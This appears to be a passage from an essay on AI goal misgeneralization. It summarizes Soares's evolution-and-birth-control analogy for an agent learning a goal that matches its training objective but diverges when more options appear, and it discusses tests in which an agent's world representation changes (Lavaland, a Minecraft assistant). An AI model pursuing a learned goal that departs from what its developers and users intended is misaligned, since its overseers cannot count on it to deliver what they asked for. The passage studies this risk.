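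In his MIRI talk, Soares compares the problem to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, but people came to want love, food and fun, which used to go along with having children. Birth control later let them have some of these without the children. Soares expects that an agent trained on a goal could similarly learn one that matches it in training but differs when more options become available. He therefore wants researchers to be able to look inside a system and check what it is pursuing. The comparison helps explain how such a mismatch could arise, but it is only suggestive, since developers can test and retrain a system much more deliberately than evolution could.

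Ordinary tests provide even less evidence about the new-model standard, because the agent usually represents the world the same way throughout. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if terrain in Lavaland were described only by colour values, their robot's simple formulas could probably not express the true objective. The Minecraft assistant has a similar limit, because it represents every goal as a grid of ten kinds of block. A direct test would change how an agent represents the world, keep the customer's order the same, and check whether the agent still delivers what the customer asked for.
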